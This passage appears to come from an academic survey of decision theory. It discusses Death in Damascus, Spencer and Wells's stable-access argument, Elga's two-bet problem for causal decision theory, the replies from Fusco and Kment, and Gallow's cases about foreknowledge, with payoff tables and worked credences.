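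In the envelope case, by contrast, you can decide to "switch to the envelope I don't have", because "the envelope I have" refers to the one you picked earlier, and your present decision can't change which one that was. The man could similarly decide to go to the city he is not now inclined towards. But R is the predictor's reliability about his final act, not about his inclinations. If he is 0.6 confident that he will stay, he should be 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58 confident that Death is in Damascus. Going against his present inclination therefore gives him a 0.58 chance of survival by his present credences, not 0.9.

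*Deontic Modality and the Semantics of Choice* (Fusco 2015) had already used a two-dimensional table to discuss choices like this one. The paper is about the words "may" and "ought", not credences, and it counts an act as permissible only if it is ratifiable. Going to either city is not ratifiable, so the man has no permissible act, even though whichever city he chooses, the other would be better.

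Schwarz himself finds Deliberational Certainty too demanding for ordinary acts. You can't become absolutely certain that you will raise your arm just by deciding to, because your muscles might have stopped working. Redescribing the act as "I decide to raise my arm" does not fully solve the problem, since you could be mistaken about what you have decided. The descriptions must also be detailed enough to distinguish all the available acts, but an experienced marksman chooses among thousands of slightly different ways of holding a rifle and has no description for most of them.

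Schwarz's solution treats each option as a bare label in the agent's probability space. Each label corresponds to an internal state that controls behaviour, much as a robot's motor command does. The agent learns from experience what tends to follow when she selects a given label, and she can become certain of the label without becoming certain of anything about the world.

This proposal excludes "the other city" even more clearly. The man has one label that usually takes him to Damascus and another that usually takes him to Aleppo. He can select either, but neither includes "the other city" in its content, and no third label would take him to whichever city he does not go to. CDT compares his two labels using p and 1 − p, which depend on q, rather than the constant 0.9.

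Randomising can change the constant. If the man lets a fair coin choose his city and Death can't foresee how it will land, Death has only an even chance of being where he goes, so the man's credence that the other city would save him falls from 0.9 to 1/2, whatever his p is. Being evenly undecided is not enough, because his act and the prediction are still correlated. In the middle row of the last table, q is also 0.5, but he still expects to go to the wrong city.

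## Whether to act on what would in fact pay more

The man in Damascus can be 0.9 confident that going to "the other city" would save him, but that phrase doesn't identify anything he can decide to do. In other games, an agent can name the act that would pay more, and may even know that it would. She may still have no good reason to do it if her knowledge depends on her expecting to do something else.

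### Actual value and the Frustrater

Spencer and Wells define the *actual value* of an act as the value of the outcome that would result if the agent did it. They hold that she objectively ought to do the act with the highest actual value, but that this can differ from what she rationally ought to do. Suppose the middle of three boxes holds $9, one of the outer boxes holds $10, and the other is empty. She objectively ought to take the box with $10, but if she doesn't know which one that is, she rationally ought to take the $9.

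In the Frustrater's game, a choice between two boxes and an envelope, the predictor's forecast determines the payoffs.

| | Forecast: box A | Forecast: box B | Forecast: envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Spencer and Wells favour taking the envelope because anyone who takes a box should expect to find it empty. CDT never recommends the envelope, so they conclude that maximising CDT value is not always rational.

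This does not yet refute the principle of causal dominance, which forbids any act that does worse than some alternative in every state the agent can't influence, because the envelope does better than each box in one state. Spencer and Wells argue against the principle with a case called the "Semi-Frustrater". The agent presses a white or a black button and receives the contents of the box of that colour. One box holds $100 and the other nothing, and the predictor has put the money in the box it expects her not to choose. She gets an extra $5 for using her right hand. The predictor scanned only half of her brain, so it is 90% reliable about right-handed presses and 50% about left-handed ones.

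| | $100 is in the white box | $100 is in the black box | Expected payoff, given the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, right hand | $105 | $5 | $15 |
| White, left hand | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Black, right hand | $5 | $105 | $15 |
| Black, left hand | $0 | $100 | $50 |

Wherever the money is, pressing a button with the left hand pays $5 less than pressing it with the right. Spencer and Wells still think the agent should use her left hand, but they deny that this commits them to one-boxing. One-boxers end up richer because they are lucky in the boxes they face. Here every room contains $105, so luck cannot explain why left-handers do better.

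### Stable access

Spencer and Wells explain these verdicts by asking whether the agent could be guided by a quantity such as actual value. She has *stable access* to a quantity if she is in a position to know that a particular act maximises it, and would still be in a position to know this on the supposition that she does that act.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know whether two-boxing would bring her $1,000 or $1,001,000. But she knows that it would bring more than one-boxing, and she would still know this after learning that she had taken both boxes. Spencer and Wells base a new argument for two-boxing on this stable access. They claim that an agent is rationally required to choose an act if she has stable access to the fact that it has the highest actual value. Two-boxing meets this condition, so she should take both boxes. The argument does not need the general principle of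 causal dominance.

In the Semi-Frustrater's game, the agent may at some moment know which act has the highest actual value, but she would lose that knowledge if she settled on that act. The same thing can happen in a game where no act dominates another. Four boxes are in a row. The two middle boxes are transparent and hold $9 each, while one of the outer boxes holds $10 and the other is empty. If the predictor forecast that she would take either box on the left, the $10 is in the outer-right box. If it forecast that she would take either box on the right, the $10 is in the outer-left box. She expects to take the middle-left box, so she knows that the outer-right box holds $10. Spencer and Wells say that she should still take one of the $9 boxes.

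Her belief that the $10 is on the right is well supported only while she expects not to take that box, so she can't rely on it to collect the money, even if the money is in fact there. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, people who take an outer box find it empty about 99 times in 100. But if a friend who can see into the boxes tells her where the money is, she has evidence that doesn't depend on her prediction of her own act, and she can act on it. Stable access therefore excludes knowledge that she has only through a forecast of her own act.

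The requirement resembles ratifiability, but it depends on what the agent knows and does not rank the acts. In Skyrms's game with three shells, shell J holds $1 if the predictor foresaw J, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor foresaw K or L, the foreseen shell holds $9 and the other of those two holds $10. Only J is ratifiable. Under a rule that always preferred ratifiable acts, an agent would have to choose J even if she was nearly sure that she would not choose it and that it was empty. Spencer and Wells require J only of an agent who is already highly confident that she will take it. Their advice still holds once she learns what she will do, but whether they give any advice can depend on what she expected beforehand.

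### Whether stable access rules out too much

Both before and after pressing the white button with her left hand, the left-handed agent knows that using her right hand instead would earn her $5 more. Stable access doesn't cover this knowledge, because the principle applies only to which act is best, not to which of two acts is better. Adding an option can therefore block the new argument for two-boxing. Suppose a nearly perfect predictor also offers an envelope, which the agent may take instead of any boxes. The envelope holds $2,000 if the predictor forecast two-boxing and is empty otherwise.

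| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes | Forecast: envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Envelope | $0 | $2,000 | $0 |

If she supposes that she takes both boxes, the envelope looks better, and vice versa. No act stably has the highest actual value, so the argument no longer supports taking two boxes. Yet two-boxing still pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in every column, and almost nobody who takes the envelope will find anything in it. It is hard to believe that offering the envelope removes the objection to one-boxing.

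Spencer and Wells suggest a partial answer, which is that in such cases the agent should maximise the most causally detailed quantity to which she does have stable access. She could hold fixed whether the million is there and let her credence about the envelope vary with her act. Two-boxing would then be best, and would stay best once she had settled on it. But this needs a full theory of which quantities to use, and that theory, rather than the simple principle about actual value, would mostly determine what she should do.

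One-boxers can reject the argument at an earlier step by denying that an agent objectively ought to maximise actual value. Ahmed suggested to Spencer and Wells that one-boxers could hold fixed only the facts about which the agent's act is no evidence. In Newcomb's problem, that excludes the contents of the opaque box. Spencer and Wells reply that if the Frustrater has in fact put $100 in box A, the agent objectively ought to take box A, whereas Ahmed's proposal favours the envelope. This counts against the proposal, though someone who already thinks the million should not be held fixed may be willing to accept that result.

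### Elga's two bets

*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) raises a problem for agents who want to hold fixed everything they do not influence. The problem applies to every theory that evaluates an act by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, weighting each by the agent's credence in it on the supposition that she performs the act. EDT and the main versions of CDT are all such theories, but they differ in the kind of supposition they use.

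In both of Elga's problems, the agent either raises her hand or keeps it down. Let D be the proposition that a particular deterministic theory gives the laws of nature, and suppose she is more than 50% confident that D is true. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand now. She is certain that she has no influence over whether D or H is true.

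In the first problem, raising her hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. She cares only about being right.

| | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise | 1 | 0 |
| Keep down | 0 | 1 |

In the second, M is a large prize and T a small one.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise | M | 0 |
| Keep down | M + T | T |

It seems obvious that she should raise her hand in the first problem, since she thinks D is probably true. The second problem has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with H in place of the million in the box, so a causal decision theorist should say she ought to keep her hand down.

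Suppose her credence in D is 0.9. If D and H are both true, she raises her hand, and if D is true and H is false, she keeps it down. If she leaves her credence in D at 0.9 while supposing that she raises her hand, her credence in H must be at least 0.9. If she leaves it at 0.9 while supposing that she keeps her hand down, her credence in H can be at most 0.1. So she cannot hold her credences in both D and H fixed across the two suppositions.

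Elga proves that no other way of supposing the acts gives both verdicts. On the supposition that she raises her hand, let a be her credence that D and H are both true, and b her credence that only H is true. On the supposition that she keeps her hand down, let d be her credence that only H is true, and f her credence that neither is.

- The first verdict requires a > d + f.
- The second requires M(a + b) < Md + T for all positive M and T. Since T may be tiny compared with M, this means a + b ≤ d.

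So a must be greater than d, and also no greater than d, which is impossible.

Common versions of CDT hold the past fixed and do not give the first verdict. Let q be her credence that she will raise her hand, and suppose that this is independent of D. Raising it would be correct only if D is true and she in fact raises it, because otherwise her raising it would have violated D. Her credence in this is 0.9q. Keeping it down would be correct if D is false, or if D is true and she in fact raises her hand, and her credence in this is 0.1 + 0.9q. Her credence that keeping it down, and so denying D, would be correct is therefore higher by 0.1 at every q, although she is 0.9 confident of D. Kment proves more generally, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, that such a theory never ranks endorsing the laws above denying them.

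If she holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary, she gets the first verdict but not the second, as she does under EDT. In the paper on counterfactuals discussed earlier, Gallow denies both that the past would have been different if she had acted otherwise and that the laws would have been. But Elga shows that credences over possible worlds can't satisfy both denials if she is more than half confident of D. A theory that did satisfy both might have to allow impossible worlds. Elga lists this among several possible responses and doesn't choose between them.

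### Fusco's defence

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco argues that the same agent can reach both verdicts because the prizes change what she expects to do. Fusco treats D as a predictor and H as its prediction that the agent will raise her hand.

In her main example, an agent in Hoboken can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A highly accurate predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it forecast that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it forecast that she would go. The agent starts out 0.75 confident that she will stay. Staying then has an expected value of $7.50 and going $3.75, so Skyrms-style deliberation makes her certain that she will stay. In another game, the predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it forecast that she would stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever it forecast. Going is worth $5 more than staying whatever her credence, so the same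 deliberation makes her certain that she will go.

The agent starts both games with the same credences, but the credences she acts on differ between the games. Fusco argues that Elga's proof rules out reaching both verdicts with one set of credences at the moment of choice, and that a deliberating agent doesn't need to do that.

If she faces both games at once, staying pays $30 if the predictors forecast it and nothing otherwise, while going pays $25 if they forecast staying and $20 if they forecast going. Going no longer dominates, so a causal decision theorist has no prior commitment to it. The two acts are equally good when she is 0.2 confident of going. Since she starts at 0.25, Skyrms's rules lead her to go to Secaucus. Fusco's own rule allows any ratifiable act, whatever the agent's initial confidence, so she may stay or go. The rule still allows her choice once she learns what it is,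 because she will then think that the alternative would have paid less.

The defence seems incomplete for Elga's own problems. Fusco holds that keeping the hand down is better in the second problem at every act credence, so the claim covers an agent who has deliberated about the first problem and is now virtually certain that she will raise her hand. If her credence in D is 0.9, her credence in H is at least 0.9. For keeping her hand down to be better in the second problem whatever the prizes, her credence in H must stay at least that high on the supposition that she keeps it down. Her credence in D can then be at most 0.1 on that supposition, so denying D has at least a 0.9 chance of being correct, and endorsing it is no better. Elga's proof therefore applies again to the credences she has at the end of her deliberation.

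Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise, and argues that she can deliberate without an answer. That is plausible in the New Jersey case, where the payoffs depend only on forecasts. But in Elga's first problem the payoffs depend on the laws, so the agent has to decide what to believe about the laws when she supposes that she performs the other act.

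### Kment's compatibility condition

Kment holds fixed all the facts that the agent's decision doesn't influence, including the past and the laws, but adds that she should assess each act only on the assumption that those facts allow it. When she considers raising her hand, she sets aside the possibilities in which the past and the laws rule out raising it, and when she considers keeping it down, she sets aside those in which they rule out keeping it down. Her credence in a fact she can't influence may therefore differ between the two assessments.

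Kment applies this to a bet of Ahmed's. The agent is certain that the past and the laws determine what she does. Let P be the proposition that they determine that she does not raise her arm. Raising it pays $10 if P is true and loses $1 if P is false, while not raising it pays $1 if P is true and loses $10 if P is false. If her credence in P is p, CDT with a fixed past values raising at 11p − 1 and not raising at 11p − 10, so it recommends raising. But she is certain that she loses $1 if she raises her arm and wins $1 if she doesn't. On Kment's account, these are the values of the two acts, so she should not raise her arm.

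His rule gives a more mixed result in Elga's problems. Let her credence in D again be 0.9 and independent of her act, and suppose that if D is false, nothing settles her act in advance. The value of endorsing D is her credence in D given that raising her hand is compatible with the past and the laws, which is 0.9q/(0.9q + 0.1). The value of denying D is 0.1/(1 − 0.9q).

| q (she will raise her hand) | Endorse D | Deny D |
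|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.182 |
| 0.99 | 0.899 | 0.917 |

At q = 0.5, she should endorse D, as Elga thinks. But once she is nearly certain that she will follow this advice, denying D looks better, because in almost every case where the past and the laws then allow her to deny it, D is false.

Kment accepts a similar verdict in a case of his own. An agent who cares only about speaking the truth is 0.6 confident that a deterministic law L holds and settles that she will deny it, 0.1 confident that L holds and settles that she will assert it, and 0.3 confident that L is false and her act is open. Asserting L is worth 0.1/0.4, or 1/4, and denying it is worth 0.3/0.9, or 1/3. She should therefore deny L, although she is 0.7 confident that it is true. Kment argues that this is plausible on reflection, since she should ignore possibilities in which the act she is assessing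 could not happen. Many people will still think that she should assert what she believes.

In Elga's second problem, Kment's rule favours raising the hand. Suppose H is equally likely to be true or false when D is false, and the prizes are $1,000,000 and $1,000. At q = 0.5, raising the hand is worth about $909,000 and keeping it down is worth about $92,000. Raising it is better at every q, so the advice does not depend on q. Kment therefore rejects the unrestricted dominance principle.

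His account also makes the right choice in Newcomb's problem depend on the agent's beliefs about determinism. An agent who is certain that the past and the laws leave her choice open should follow CDT and take two boxes, while one who is certain that they settle it should follow EDT and take one. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and she thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is there. If she thinks the past gives one of her acts a chance of 0.9999 without settling it, one-boxing has an expected value of $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she thinks the past settles her act, the expected values are $990,000 and $11,000.

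Kment replies that the jump is unsurprising, because the relevant credences jump too. Given that one-boxing is compatible with the past and the laws, the agent's credence in the million is 0.5 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. This explains the jump, but it relies on the compatibility condition, which a critic of the jump will doubt.

Joyce proposed nearly the opposite, that the agent should ignore the possibilities in which the laws already settle her act, because she faces no real decision in them. Kment objects with the example of someone very confident that determinism is true. She can bet on it, which pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing otherwise, or bet against it, which loses $1,000,000 if it is true and pays $1 otherwise. If she followed Joyce's proposal, she would bet against it to win the dollar.

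### Deciding with foreknowledge

An agent might also learn about the future directly. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow imagines an oracle whose reports are caused by the future events they describe, just as past events cause our memories. Suppose a bet on a fair coin would gain the agent $100 on heads and lose her $50 on tails, and the oracle tells her the coin will land tails. If CDT used only the coin's chances, it would value the bet at $25 and recommend it. Gallow instead holds fixed any fact that the agent's choice doesn't influence, including how the coin lands. The agent is certain of tails, so the bet is worth −$50 and she should refuse it. This remains true if she also learns whether she will bet.

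The advice can change if her choice affects the event that the oracle describes. She must flip either a black coin, which has a 2/3 chance of heads, or a white one. The black coin wins her $90 on heads and loses her $90 on tails, and flipping the white coin pays nothing. The oracle says that whichever coin she flips will land tails. If she will flip the black coin, flipping it loses her $90. If she will flip the white one, the prophecy is about that coin and tells her nothing about how the black coin would have landed, so flipping the black one instead would be worth $30. With q as her credence that she will flip the black coin, its CDT value is

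−90q + 30(1 − q) = 30 − 120q

CDT therefore recommends the black coin when q is below 0.25 and the white coin when q is above 0.25. As in Death in Damascus, if she learns that she will choose the coin CDT recommends, CDT no longer recommends it.

In another case, the advice supports whatever the agent expects to do. A pauper going into battle can spend his savings on armour, which raises his chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.9. The oracle tells him that he will survive. The armour is probably what saves him if he is going to buy it, but he will survive without it if he isn't. If his life is worth 10 and his savings 1, and q is now his credence that he will buy, then buying is worth 9 + q and not buying is worth 11 − 9q. Buying is therefore better only when q is above 0.2.

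Gallow thinks CDT is defective because it makes what is rational depend on the agent's prediction of her own choice. But he defends its comparisons of the two acts by asking how a better-informed friend would see them. The oracle has said that the pauper will survive, not that he will survive whatever he does. So if he buys the armour, a friend who knows that it will save him would not call it a waste.

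The same test counts against choices that only bring good news. Suppose one of two presents contains a toy and the other a lump of coal, and an oracle says that the present you will put a sticker on holds the toy. Putting the sticker on your own present makes you confident that you have the toy. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock's theory recommends this, but a friend who could see inside the presents would find it pointless. Gallow says that CDT is right to rank both placements equally, since the toy is already in one of the presents.

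An agent also shouldn't always treat foreknowledge as fixed. In one case, she can take either $1 or $100, and an oracle tells her that she will take the $1. Gallow says she should take the $100. As she reaches for the $100, she should become less confident that the oracle was right or that she remembers the prophecy correctly. If she takes the $1 after all, she may have known that she would, but that knowledge depended on her choosing badly and gave her no reason to take the $1.
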